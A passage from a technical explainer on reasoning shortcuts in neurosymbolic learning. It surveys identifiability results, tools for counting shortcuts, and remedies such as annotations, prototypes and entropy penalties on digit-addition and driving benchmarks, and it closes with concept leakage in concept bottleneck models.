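The count gives the number of wrong readings that fit, but not how likely training is to find one or how much harm it would do. Even a single shortcut can be a problem, because for the exclusive-or with separate processing, the flipped reading fits as well as the right one. The formula also assumes the rule is given, and a system that has to learn its rule too has more ways to go wrong.

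### When the network is unsure

A remapping can also be a mixture. For a pedestrian, a system might give "pedestrian only" and "red light only" a probability of 0.5 each. Both mean "stop", so the mixture fits as well as either reading alone. For systems that use probabilistic logic, Marconato and colleagues proved that every best-fitting mixture is made up of deterministic remappings that also fit. Two such remappings can be mixed in infinitely many ways, although a system that treats its symbols as independent can't represent all of these mixtures.

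If the count is zero, one might still worry that some mixture could fit. An *identifiability theorem*, which Marconato and colleagues present in their 2026 introduction, rules this out for many systems. A quantity is identifiable if the data allow only one value for it. The theorem requires that the inference layer gain nothing by mixing combinations that lead to different decisions, a condition called *extremality*. If c and c′ are two such combinations and λ is any weight between 0 and 1, then

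max β(λc + (1 − λ)c′) < max(max β(c), max β(c′)),

where max β stands for the probability of the most likely decision. For example, the digits 0 and 1 give the sum 1 with certainty, and the digits 0 and 2 give the sum 2 with certainty. An even mixture of the two pairs gives each sum a probability of only 0.5.

The proof starts with the requirement that a perfect fit give the right decision a probability of 1 for every training scene. Under extremality, a mixture can do this only if every combination in it leads to the right decision. If we pick one combination from each mixture and discard the rest, we therefore get a deterministic remapping that also fits. If there are no deterministic shortcuts, this remapping must be the identity. Since this holds whichever combinations we pick, the extractor was not mixing combinations.

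If the count is zero and the condition holds, a perfect fit yields the right symbols for the scenes the data cover. Probabilistic logic, the semantic loss, and Logic Tensor Networks with standard fuzzy operators all meet the condition. A layer that rounded probabilities before applying the rule would not meet it, because a 60–40 mixture could then fit perfectly.

### How wrong can symbols be if decisions are nearly right?

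The theorem describes a perfect fit to unlimited data. Statistical learning theory can also deal with limited data and occasional wrong decisions.

*Analysis for Abductive Learning and Neural-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Yang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) measures how much a rule reveals about the symbols. Its *knowledge complexity* is the average number of symbol combinations that the recorded decision rules out. With C combinations, the maximum is C − 1, reached when every decision leaves only the true combination. In the driving task, C is 4. "Go" rules out three combinations and "stop" rules out one, so if half the pictures are labeled "go", the knowledge complexity is 2. For Y = 2A + B, it is always 3, the maximum.

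Yang and colleagues prove that if the value is below C − 1 and the network can learn any mapping, some extractor has zero error on decisions and infinite error on symbols. They measure error by the negative logarithm of the probability that the system gives to the truth, which is infinite wherever that probability is zero. A driving system that swaps the pedestrian and red-light symbols, and is certain of them, therefore has infinite error even though it correctly reads scenes with neither or both.

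They also derive upper bounds for networks with restricted outputs. One restriction limits how confident the extractor can be. Another assumes that earlier training on annotated data keeps the probability of every wrong combination below a small number ε. Under either restriction, the expected gap between symbol error and decision error is at most ½ ln(C − D) plus a constant that depends on the restriction, where D is the knowledge complexity. With N training examples, the bound has further terms, one of which shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. These results indicate what should help, but they are poor guarantees. When confidence is limited, the constant remains even if the rule determines every symbol. The bound for earlier training assumes that the extractor gives wrong combinations little weight, which is much of what a developer would want to prove.

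To test the trend, Yang and colleagues built six versions of the digit-addition task, each with 30,000 training examples but different knowledge complexity. The share of digits that Logic Tensor Networks read correctly fell steadily from 39 percent at the highest complexity to 7 percent at the lowest. DeepProbLog's results were less regular, at 23, 33, 53, 43, 35 and 3 percent in the same order. Repeated runs often differed by 20 points or more, so knowledge complexity is at best a rough predictor of how well a given system will learn its symbols.

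Much stronger guarantees are possible if one network reads every object separately. Wang, Tsamoura and Roth (2023), in *On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision*, study this case for objects drawn independently of each other. Their condition is that the rule is *M-unambiguous*, meaning that when all M objects have the same value, changing them all to another shared value always changes the decision. Sums meet this condition, since two 3s make 6 and two 8s make 16. The exclusive-or doesn't, since two 0s and two 1s both give 0.

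In the two-digit case, suppose 1 percent of the sums are wrong, and let R be the share of digits that the network misreads. The network misreads exactly one digit in a pair with probability 2R(1 − R), and the sum is then always wrong. So 2R(1 − R) is at most 0.01, which means R is either below about 0.5 percent or above about 99.5 percent.

The second possibility is that the network misreads nearly every digit but its errors nearly always cancel out. There are only 90 ways to mistake one digit for another, so such a network would make the same mistake twice in at least 1.1 percent of pairs, such as reading two 3s as two 8s. All those sums would be wrong, which is more than the 1 percent we started with. The network must therefore read at least 99.5 percent of digits correctly.

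Multiplication allows only a weaker bound, because one misread digit may not change the product. For example, 0 × 1 and 0 × 2 are both 0. In such cases, Wang and colleagues show that symbol error grows at most like the M-th root of decision error. If a rule is not M-unambiguous, there is no bound, and a network can get every decision right while misreading every symbol. In their experiments with weighted sums and known weights, networks read more than 98 percent of digits correctly, even when each example had ten digits.

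The theorem depends on the independence assumption. Separate processing did not prevent shortcuts when Marconato and colleagues trained systems on only 16 pairs of digits, but this doesn't contradict the theorem because the digits were not independent. Each pair consisted of two even or two odd digits, so the training data may not have included the pairs whose sums would have exposed a wrong reading.

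Using different networks for different objects weakens the guarantee too. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the first image always shows a 1 and the second always shows a 7. If the first network outputs 7 and the second outputs 1, the sum is still 8. To rule this out, they have to assume that neither network is always wrong. They consider this assumption mild, and a small set of annotated images can help to establish it.

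The driving rule shows how this approach differs from counting. With a separate network for each symbol and all four scenes in the data, the count is zero. But the rule fails Wang and colleagues' condition for multiple networks, which requires a guarantee for every possible data set, including one in which every picture has a red light. The car always stops in that data set, so its decisions give no information about pedestrians.

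### Checking a task before training

Nobody can list the remappings by hand for a task of realistic size. Two yes-or-no symbols allow 4⁴ = 256 remappings, three allow more than 16 million, and five allow about 10⁴⁸. The public test suite rsbench therefore includes a tool called countrss, which Bortolotti and colleagues developed to estimate the number of shortcuts. As Marconato and colleagues explain, it works in three steps:

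1. It represents each remapping as a table of zeros and ones that shows which true concept leads to which symbol.
2. It translates the rules, the data and any annotations into a logical formula that only the fitting tables satisfy.
3. It passes the formula to an approximate counter, which estimates the number of solutions to within a chosen margin of error, with a chosen probability.

In the driving task, the table for the swap satisfies the formula. A table in which the system never detects pedestrians does not.

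The tool assumes separate processing because the formula would otherwise be far too large for current solvers. It can therefore miss most of the shortcuts available to a network that sees the whole scene. A low estimate is reassuring only if the network also uses separate processing.

In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura and colleagues test whether any shortcuts exist, rather than estimating how many there are. They give the rules to a logic solver, exclude the intended reading and have the solver search for another one that fits. If it finds none, the rules have settled what the symbols mean. Checking a proposed alternative is quick, but proving that none exists can be as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution.

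Testing only pairwise swaps, such as 1 for 2 or "red light" for "pedestrian", would save a developer effort, but it can't show that the symbols are settled. Takemura and colleagues prove that the symbols are settled only if no swap fits, and they give an example where no swap fits but other readings do. Three symbols take the values 0, 1 and 2, and each must be one more than the symbol before it, with 0 following 2. The intended reading is (0, 1, 2). Every swap breaks this rule. For example, exchanging 0 and 1 gives (1, 0, 2), where 0 does not follow 1. But (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) both fit, because they move all three values along together. The colors of a traffic light would have the same problem if the rules described only the order in which they appear.

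Another example has five digits and only four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The first two sums settle the digits 0 and 1. The other two also fit if the network reads 2, 3 and 4 as 3, 2 and 3, or as 4, 1 and 2. So rules can settle some symbols and leave others open. *A Learnability Analysis on Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (He and Li, 2025) shows more generally that the expected symbol error grows with the disagreement among the solutions that fit. Here the three solutions agree on 0 and 1, so those readings are safe.

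Both wrong solutions use one symbol for two different digits, so neither would fit if the network had to keep all five digits distinct. Takemura and colleagues ran their test on rsbench tasks with and without this requirement and stopped counting at 10,000.

| Task | Wrong readings that fit | Wrong readings that keep all symbols distinct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exclusive-or of two bits | 1 | 1 |
| Four sums of the digits 0 to 4 | 2 | 0 |
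| Sums of two even or two odd digits | 35 | 1 |
| Real driving scenes (BDD-OIA) | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more |
| Simulated driving scenes (SDD-OIA) | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more |

The second column is more relevant to most trained systems because ordinary training on decisions does not keep symbols distinct, as DeepProbLog's merged digits showed. The driving figures are tentative because they come from 2 to 8 made-up scenes per task, and a full training set could rule out many of the wrong readings. The test also assumes that each network output means the same thing in every picture, so, like countrss, it can't rule out that a network's "red light" symbol means different things in different scenes.

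Takemura and colleagues also measured how many symbols' meanings a person would have to set by hand before the rules settled the rest. In the digit tasks, one or two were enough. For the real driving scenes, their method had to set all 21, so the rules contributed almost nothing with so few examples.

Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf (2026), in *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference*, look for symmetries in the rules instead. They treat the remappings that preserve every decision as a mathematical group, which existing software for finding symmetries in graphs can compute. A group contains only remappings that another remapping can reverse. In the driving task, it includes at most 6 of the 27 remappings that fit, because the other 21 merge different scenes and can't be reversed.

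### Do real tasks meet the assumptions?

The most doubtful assumption is that the true concepts determine the decision. Suppose a training picture shows a queue of cars but no red light or pedestrian, and the recorded decision is "stop". Under the two-symbol rule, the system can reach that decision only by switching on a symbol for something that isn't there. Any remapping that fits perfectly must therefore get some symbols wrong, which rules out the intended reading. A symbol for queues would solve this case but not others, such as a police officer waving the car to a halt.

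The picture may also not show the reason for a decision. Suppose the rule requires the car to stop for red lights and pedestrians but allows either decision at a clear junction. In its basic form, DeepProbLog then gives "stop" and "go" a probability of 0.5 each. If the recorded drivers stopped at 60 percent of clear junctions, the system could match them by giving "red light" a probability of 0.2 when there is none: 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. Marconato and colleagues proved that when the true concepts leave the decision open, the only best fits can be mixtures like this, which are not combinations of deterministic shortcuts. Finding no deterministic shortcuts then does not rule out this kind of error.

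Marconato and colleagues consider the assumption met in digit addition and BDD-OIA, but acknowledge that it can fail in practice if the list of concepts is too narrow. For digits, it holds by definition. For BDD-OIA, it may hold for the scenes themselves, but it holds less well in the recorded data because of the poor annotations mentioned earlier. A developer with some annotated pictures can look for violations by searching for pairs with identical annotations but different decisions. Each such pair means that a concept is missing from the list or a picture was labeled wrongly.

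The pictures must also reveal the true concepts, and they don't when a van hides a pedestrian or glare hides a traffic light. Real systems also seldom fit their data perfectly. In Yang and colleagues' test on BDD-OIA, DeepProbLog got 69 percent of decisions and 58 percent of symbols right, so the identifiability theorem would not apply to it even if the count were zero. Wang and colleagues' bounds allow for wrong decisions but require independently drawn objects, which street scenes rarely provide. For example, people tend to cross when the cars have a red light.

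## Which training methods keep symbols tied to their meanings?

When rules and examples allow several readings of the symbols, training a network on decisions does not favor the correct one. Developers can make the correct reading more likely by adding information, such as annotations or further rules, or by limiting what the network can learn. Each method excludes some wrong readings but leaves others.

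### Annotations, extra rules and extra tasks

The most direct remedy is to have people label the true concepts in some of the training pictures. Training then adds a penalty for each label, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the extractor gives to the labeled value. If a person has labeled a red light and the extractor gives it a probability of 0.9, the penalty is about 0.1. If the probability is 0.1, the penalty is about 2.3. An extractor that swaps red lights and pedestrians therefore does badly on the labeled pictures even though its decisions are right. If the labels cover every symbol in every possible combination, only the intended reading fits them.

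Partial annotation can leave some shortcuts in place. In the two-symbol task, annotating driving scenes that contain only a pedestrian or only a red light removes 24 of the 26 shortcuts. But when a scene contains both, a network that processes the whole image at once can still output any of the three "stop" combinations, and two of those are wrong.

Extra rules can help keep symbols tied to their meanings without annotations. In their 2026 introduction, Marconato and colleagues suggest adding a symbol for green lights and a rule that red and green never appear together. If a pedestrian is on the road while the light is green, an extractor that has swapped the symbols for pedestrians and red lights reports red and green at once, which breaks the rule. This works only if the training data contains such scenes and someone finds a rule that is both true and relevant. Digit addition has no such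 rule to add, because any change would turn the task into something other than addition.

A network may also satisfy a rule without learning anything from it. An extractor that never reports a green light can't break the rule about red and green. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, tested for this with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They removed every label for the digit 6 and supplied this rule instead: if an image looks like a 9 when turned upside down, it is a 6. The system trained with the semantic loss satisfied the rule by never reading a rotated 6 as a 9, and both it and DeepProbLog recognized none of the 6s. Takemura and Inoue's own method, which encodes the rules as a matrix and ties each logical statement to one network output, recognized 92 percent of the 6s. An older system,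 DeepStochLog, recognized 98 percent. On a second collection of digits, the two fell to 42 and 57 percent, respectively.

Takemura and Inoue also tried adding rules and examples step by step. They started with the sums 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4, which don't determine how to read the digits 2, 3 and 4. The table gives the percentage of digits that each system read correctly. NeurASP is another system that combines a network with a logic solver.

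| Sums in training | Takemura and Inoue's method | NeurASP | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks | DeepProbLog |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The original four | 41.1 | 41.1 | 19.1 | 19.1 | 0.2 |
| Plus 0 + 2 | 68.3 | 97.4 | 19.1 | 19.1 | 0.2 |
| Plus 0 + 2 and 0 + 3 | 80.1 | 91.7 | 19.4 | 19.1 | 0.2 |
| Plus 0 + 2 and 0 + 4 | 81.8 | 99.4 | 23.2 | 19.1 | 0.2 |
| Plus all three | 99.5 | 99.3 | 27.1 | 19.1 | 0.2 |

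The sum 0 + 2 = 2 determines the digit 2, and with it 3 and 4, so only the intended reading fits from the second row on. Any further gain comes from easier training, not less ambiguity. The lowest scores probably don't reflect shortcuts. A system that gets the sums right must read 0 and 1 correctly, and these make up about 41 percent of the test digits, so a system that scores 19 percent must also be getting sums wrong. The rules in Takemura and Inoue's worked example also reveal more about the digits than addition does. For the sum 5, they accept only a 2 followed by a 3, although 1 + 4 is also 5. Restricting the answer this way comes close to labeling the digits.

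Some useful rules have exceptions, so Song and Hoehndorf (2026) make extra rules soft in *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning*. A combination that breaks a soft rule remains possible, but its weight is multiplied by e^(−βλ), where λ is the importance of that rule and β is the overall strength of the soft rules. If both are 1, a scene that breaks a rule by having both red and green lights keeps 37 percent of its weight. A strict rule would reduce the weight to zero, and if the rule were wrong, the network could never learn to report a scene that really occurs.

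Song and Hoehndorf tested their method on digit addition with a network that could confuse the left and right digits. Symbol F1 was 22 without soft rules, 26 with rules unrelated to digit order, and 50 with a rule about digit order. The last rule works only because the researchers built the data with a known order, but the comparison shows that extra rules help little unless they address the ambiguity. Randomly deleting soft rules gradually lowered symbol quality. A planted rule that favored a shortcut pulled the system towards that shortcut, and giving the rule more weight strengthened the effect.

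Developers can also train one extractor on several tasks that share its symbols. A reading then has to fit the rules of every task, but some tasks rule out many more misreadings than others. Suppose the training data are a 4 followed by a 5 and a 3 followed by a 2. The misreading described earlier, which turns 2, 3, 4 and 5 into 4, 1, 3 and 6, gets both sums right. If the system must also say whether the first digit is larger, this misreading fails on the second pair, because 1 is not larger than 4. But the network can instead read 3 as 4 and 2 as 1, and still get both tasks right.

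Products exclude more readings, since 4 and 5 are the only digits with a sum of 9 and a product of 20. The network could still swap 4 and 5 without changing either result, so these two examples are a slight exception to Marconato and colleagues' conclusion that sums and products together leave only the intended reading. Adding the question about the larger digit would settle the order. This remedy requires recorded decisions for every task, and many applications have no natural second task that separates the symbols that matter.

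### Remedies without annotations

Processing each object separately prevents a network from mixing up the properties of different objects and sharply reduces the number of possible remappings. But it requires knowing where each object is. In street scenes, people have to draw boxes around the objects or use another network to find them, and that network's errors then enter the training. Separate processing also can't prevent a network from misreading a digit the same way everywhere it appears.

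Reconstruction adds a second network, called a decoder, that is trained to redraw the input from the symbols and some extra numbers for style, such as the slant of the handwriting. This discourages the extractor from using one symbol for two different things. In the two-example addition task, a network could read 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 4, 1, 5 and 4. Both sums are right, but the decoder receives a 4 for both the 2 and the 5, so it can't redraw both correctly unless the style numbers reveal which digit was in the input.

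Reconstruction does not detect a one-to-one relabeling. If the network reads 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 4, 1, 3 and 6, the decoder can learn to draw a 2 whenever it receives a 4. Of the 60 readings that fit the two sums, 36 keep the four digits distinct, so even perfect reconstruction leaves 35 wrong readings possible. The decoder also makes training slower and harder. Redrawing a pedestrian in a dashcam picture requires separating the person from the background, which Marconato and colleagues consider impractical without boxes or outlines for the objects.

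*Contrastive learning* has a similar effect and is easier to train. It rewards the network for giving the same symbols to altered copies of one picture and different symbols to different pictures. Developers have to choose the alterations carefully, since rotating a 6 can turn it into a 9.

A less demanding remedy is to penalize the network when it doesn't spread its predictions evenly over all values of a symbol. Training averages the predictions over a batch of examples and measures how even the average is by its *entropy*, which is highest when all values are equally likely. The penalty is 1 minus the entropy divided by its maximum. A network that uses only five of the ten digits, each equally often, incurs a penalty of 1 − ln 5 / ln 10 = 0.30. If the digits are evenly distributed, a network that relabels them one-to-one incurs no penalty. The penalty can also push symbols away from the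 truth when a concept is rare. If one picture in ten contains a pedestrian, a perfect "pedestrian" symbol incurs a penalty of 0.53, which the network could lower by reporting pedestrians who aren't there.

If a network mixes up the digits' names but still gives each digit its own name, the mistake is easy to repair. After training, a person can show the network a labeled image of each digit and correct the names. This makes reconstruction or the entropy penalty more useful, but renaming can't separate two digits that the network has merged.

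### The 2023 digit experiments

Marconato and colleagues tested several of these remedies in 2023 on MNIST-EvenOdd, a version of the addition task that uses only 16 of the 100 digit pairs, 8 with even digits and 8 with odd digits. The missing pairs let a network swap even and odd digits without changing the sum. For example, it can read a 4 and an 8 as a 9 and a 3, which also add up to 12. All systems processed each digit separately, and the annotations covered only the digits 4 and 9. The table gives decision F1 and then symbol F1, averaged over ten runs.

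| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 85.1 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 0.2 | 98.1 / 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 79.8 / 0.1 | 99.5 / 0.1 | 76.3 / 0.0 |
| Entropy | 98.1 / 0.1 | 99.4 / 0.1 | 81.9 / 53.9 |
| Annotations | 84.9 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 21.5 | 98.1 / 0.2 |
| Reconstruction and entropy | 75.4 / 0.2 | 99.6 / 0.1 | 97.9 / 38.1 |
| Reconstruction and annotations | 84.0 / 1.9 | 99.3 / 61.5 | 98.1 / 0.2 |
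| Entropy and annotations | 91.9 / 88.0 | 99.4 / 41.5 | 98.2 / 98.6 |
| All three | 95.4 / 96.2 | 99.5 / 47.2 | 98.1 / 98.5 |

No remedy worked reliably by itself. The best result from a single remedy was a symbol F1 of 54, for Logic Tensor Networks with the entropy penalty, but decision F1 fell by 16 points. All three remedies together raised symbol F1 above 95 for DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks, but the semantic loss stayed below 50. Marconato and colleagues suspect this is because the semantic loss is more flexible. It outputs the decision from a separate network layer, which can get the sum right without getting the digits right.

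The number of readings that fit these pairs explains part of this pattern. Of the 35 wrong readings that fit, only the one that swaps even and odd digits keeps all ten digits distinct, so reconstruction and entropy can't rule it out.

The failure of annotations is more surprising, because in theory they rule out every shortcut here. If the network reads a 4 correctly, the sum 4 + 8 = 12 determines the 8, and the remaining pairs determine the other even digits in the same way. A correctly read 9 does the same for the odd digits. Yet with annotations alone, DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks had a symbol F1 near zero. They must have misread even the annotated digits, since two correct digits out of ten would have given them about 20. The semantic loss system scored about that. So a developer can rule out every shortcut in theory and still end up with the wrong symbols. The tuning may have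 contributed, because the researchers followed common practice and chose the training settings that gave the best decisions.

A second experiment, MNIST-AddMul, used only three pairs of digits and asked for their sum, their product or both.

| Task | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sums only | 68.1 / 0.0 | 99.5 / 0.0 | 67.4 / 0.0 |
| Products only | 100.0 / 37.6 | 100.0 / 76.1 | 98.1 / 78.1 |
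| Sums and products | 100.0 / 99.8 | 100.0 / 99.8 | 98.3 / 98.3 |

When trained only on products, the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks always misread one of the digits, although their average accuracy was fairly good. Training on both tasks fixed this for all three systems without any annotated digits. This was the most reliable remedy in the study, but the test was easy because it used very few digits and a second task that suited them unusually well.

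### A few labeled examples per symbol

More recent work tries to get the benefit of annotation from very few labels. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, use *prototypes*. Their network turns each image into a list of numbers z, which we can picture as a point in space. The prototype m of a symbol value, such as the digit 4, is the average of the points for its labeled images. The probability that a new image shows a value c depends on how close its point is to each prototype:

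p(c) = exp(−‖z − m_c‖²) / Σ exp(−‖z − m_c′‖²),

where the sum runs over all possible values c′. If the squared distance is 1 to the prototype for 4, 3 to the prototype for 9, and very large to all others, the network reads a 4 with a probability of 0.88.

With prototypes, what the network learns from an unannotated image also depends on how much the image resembles the annotated examples. In an ordinary extractor, such an image affects training only through its decision. Andolfi and Giunchiglia prove that annotating one image per value can exclude as many deterministic shortcuts as annotating every image, if images with the same true value form a separate cluster around one prototype. The proof assumes that the network already groups images by the property that the symbol names.

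They tested prototypes with one labeled image per value on MNIST-EvenOdd and on Kand-Logic, a task about patterns of colored shapes. For comparison, they first trained ordinary extractors on the same labeled images and more than 150 altered copies, then trained them on decisions as usual. The table gives symbol F1 on a scale of 0 to 100.

| System and task | No labels | Training on labels first | Prototypes |
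| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepProbLog, digits | 4 | 55 | 96 |
| Semantic loss, digits | 4 | 42 | 98 |
| Logic Tensor Networks, digits | 5 | 39 | 95 |
| DeepProbLog, shapes | 25 | 91 | 94 |
| Semantic loss, shapes | 20 | 90 | 92 |
| Logic Tensor Networks, shapes | 22 | 90 | 90 |

For the digits, the labels helped far more with prototypes than without them. For the shapes, almost all the gain came from the labels themselves, probably because all triangles look much alike. Andolfi and Giunchiglia also retested the 2023 remedies and again found that no single one was enough. Prototypes also worked with the semantic loss, for which every combination of those remedies had failed.

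The method works much less well when some values have no labeled examples. It can place a prototype for an unlabeled value near the average of the known ones, but on Kand-Logic, DeepProbLog's symbol F1 still fell from 94 to 65 with one value unlabeled and to 42 with two. Someone therefore has to know the full list of values and find an example of each.

*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (September 2026) combines prototypes with a search through the readings the rules allow. If the recorded sum is 10, the candidates are the nine pairs from 1 and 9 to 9 and 1. The system scores each candidate by how well its digits match the prototypes, gives better matches more weight, and trains the extractor on the weighted mixture. If only two candidates remain, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, the basic version weights them 0.75 and 0.25. The search replaces candidates at random during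 training, so a bad initial set need not last. Developers don't have to design a new training objective for each task, but they must generate suitable candidates.

The researchers compared this system, again with one labeled example per value, with two others: an earlier search without prototypes, and prototypes plus the semantic loss. Their third task, Visual Sudoku, is to decide whether a 4-by-4 board of handwritten digits follows the rules of Sudoku. The rules don't determine which name belongs to which digit, because a valid board stays valid under any of the 4! = 24 ways to rename its four digits. The table gives the percentage of symbols that each system identified correctly.

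| Task | Search without prototypes | Prototypes and semantic loss | Search with prototypes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 27.3 | 85.4 | 96.4 |
| Visual Sudoku | 31.8 | 98.8 | 98.6 |
| Kand-Logic | not tested | 91.5 | 90.3 |

The new method is clearly better only on MNIST-EvenOdd, although it trained in half the time of the other method on Visual Sudoku. The 85.4 in the middle column is well below the 98 percent that Andolfi and Giunchiglia reported for the same combination, and its standard deviation across ten runs was 17 points. Some runs evidently still learned shortcuts, so one good run with prototypes is weak evidence that the next will be good.

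### Remedies on real driving scenes

Results are much weaker on BDD-OIA, the collection of dashcam pictures with 21 symbols. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues found that the entropy penalty raised DeepProbLog's symbol F1 from 39 to 48 without annotations and slightly improved its decisions. Annotations alone raised the score to about 60, and adding the penalty raised it by only about one more point.

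Andolfi and Giunchiglia annotated 126 of the pictures. Prototypes raised DeepProbLog's symbol F1 only from 8 to 16, and the standard deviations were about as large as the scores. The two studies' figures are not directly comparable, as their different starting points show. The clearest improvement was that the system merged far fewer combinations of symbols. An ordinary DeepProbLog trained with the same annotations got worse as the researchers added more pictures labeled only with decisions, but the version with prototypes did not.

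Song and Hoehndorf tried soft traffic rules on a simplified version with six symbols and two decisions. Symbol F1 was 31 for DeepProbLog, 33 with strict extra rules, 36 with soft ones and 46 with full annotation. The soft rules closed about a third of the gap between no annotation and full annotation. Every system got between 76.5 and 77 percent of decisions right, so a developer looking only at the decisions would not have noticed the difference in symbol F1.

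Marconato and colleagues list ten kinds of remedy in their introduction and report that researchers had evaluated four of them on BDD-OIA: annotations, prototypes, entropy and abduction. None removed all shortcuts. For the other six, including reconstruction and training on several tasks, they list no BDD-OIA evaluation. They say reconstruction prevents all shortcuts in digit addition, a simpler task, but this can't be true of every version, since reconstruction left symbol F1 near zero on MNIST-EvenOdd.

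### Is annotation the answer?

Reasoning shortcuts can be seen as a result of saving money on annotation. In principle, developers of a safety-critical system should pay for the labels, because complete and correct annotations leave only the intended reading. A company that runs a fleet of test cars can presumably afford to have people label pedestrians.

Complete annotation is hard to achieve, however. The 126 pictures that Andolfi and Giunchiglia used required 2,646 marks. One picture for each of the roughly 2 million combinations of 21 symbols would require 44 million, and many combinations would be hard to photograph. Marconato and colleagues point out that without those pictures, a flexible extractor may fit every annotated combination and get the rest right only by luck. This could happen to the driving system that has never seen annotations for a pedestrian next to a red light. Testing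 on more pictures from the same source won't reveal the problem if they lack the same combinations.

How serious this is depends on the extractor. If it examines each object separately, what it learns about pedestrians in one scene carries over to others, so annotators don't need to label every combination of objects. A network that processes the whole scene at once may also generalize well, but the training objective doesn't guarantee it. The quality of the annotations also matters. In BDD-OIA, the annotations for left turns were so poor that training on them did not fix the corresponding symbols.

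Developers can get by with fewer labels if they choose carefully what to annotate. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* gives an example with the digits 0 to 3, where the training sums are 0 + 3 = 3 and 1 + 2 = 3. If every digit must have its own symbol, eight readings of the digits fit both sums. Labeling the 0 also settles the 3 and leaves two readings, and labeling the 1 then leaves only one, so two labels are enough for four digits. The paper's repair procedure generalizes this. It finds a wrong reading that still fits, fixes the correct meaning of one symbol that the reading gets wrong, and repeats until no wrong reading remains. The procedure doesn't always find the smallest set of labels, which the paper proves can be computationally very hard to find. Developers can also use a model's uncertainty about its symbols, if the model reports it, to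 direct annotators to doubtful pictures.

Developers of a real system may do better to start with the confusions that would cause harm. For the car, the first pictures should be ones that help it tell pedestrians from red lights, including pictures that contain both.

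## Can a symbol trained on human annotations still mislead?

Complete and correct annotations would rule out misassigned symbols, at least for the scenes they cover, but a symbol's exact value could still carry extra information to the inference layer, a problem called leakage. Annotations determine only whether a symbol should be high or low, so small differences within "high" or "low" can carry other information. A symbol can therefore agree with the annotations on every test picture while the decision depends partly on information that the symbol's name doesn't describe.

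### How 0.62 and 0.58 can lead to different decisions

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that recommends cancer treatment from biopsy images. One of its symbols is the tumor's grade, or how aggressive the tumor looks under a microscope. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but the system has no symbol for that. If the images contain any hint of spread, training can encode that information in the value for the grade.

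Suppose a group of biopsies look much alike. Pathologists have annotated 60 percent of them as high-grade, and half of the patients have a cancer that has spread. An extractor without leakage would give the symbol "high grade" a value of 0.60 for all of them. A leaky extractor might give 0.62 when it detects signs of spread and 0.58 when it doesn't. A doctor who reads the symbol would see roughly the same grade in both cases. But if the inference layer multiplies the value by 50 and subtracts 30, the results are 1 and −1, which the logistic function converts to probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27 for the stronger treatment.

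Joint training, which teaches the extractor and the inference layer together, rewards this code. It minimizes

λ · (error on the annotations) + (error on the decisions),

where λ is the weight on the annotations. With the logarithmic penalty described earlier, moving from 0.60 to 0.62 and 0.58 raises the average annotation error by only 0.0008. The decision error falls from 0.69 to 0.31. With these numbers, λ would have to exceed about 450 before the code stopped paying off. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, used a λ of 1 for knee x-rays and 0.01 for birds, the same values as Koh and colleagues.

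The code also spoils interventions. If a pathologist confirms the high grade by setting the symbol to 1, the inference layer computes 50 − 30 = 20 and recommends the stronger treatment with near certainty, whether or not the cancer has spread. The correction erases the information about spread and gives the inference layer a value far outside the range it learned to use.

### Joint and separate training

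Margeloiu and colleagues tested how much information a single symbol can carry by training systems to grade arthritis from knee x-rays with only one of the ten usual symbols. They compared these systems with a predictor that received the radiologists' own value for the same concept. The table gives the typical error in the grade (root mean square) for two of the ten concepts and for all ten together.

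| Training | Concept 1 only | Concept 10 only | All ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joint | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Radiologists' values | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

With joint training, one symbol did almost as well as ten. It also did far better than the true value of the concept it was named after, so most of its usefulness must have come from something else in the x-ray. Symbols trained sequentially or independently stayed much closer to the radiologists' values, so Margeloiu and colleagues suggested that independent training may be the only safe choice.

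Leakage can occur even in sequential training, where the extractor is trained without any information about the decision. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits, trained an extractor with the two symbols "is 4" and "is 5", and then trained a second network to tell from the two values whether a digit was odd or even. The correct value of both symbols was always 0, so the second network should have been right half the time, but it was right 69 percent of the time.

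This happens because a probability reflects how far a picture lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4". Some digits look more like a 4 than others, so the value of "is 4" gives a rough idea of the digit's shape, which helps to predict whether it is odd. The extractor was not rewarded for encoding this information. It was a by-product of using probabilities, and the second network learned to use it. Mahinpei and colleagues found the same effect with meaningless concepts made from random cuts through the data, and the effect grew with the number of such concepts.

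Independent training blocks this route because the inference layer learns from the annotations, which are all 0 or 1, so it can't learn what the difference between 0.62 and 0.58 means. But this can reduce accuracy, because the layer also hasn't learned to handle the extractor's uncertain or wrong outputs.

### Correct symbols and a decision that depends on something else

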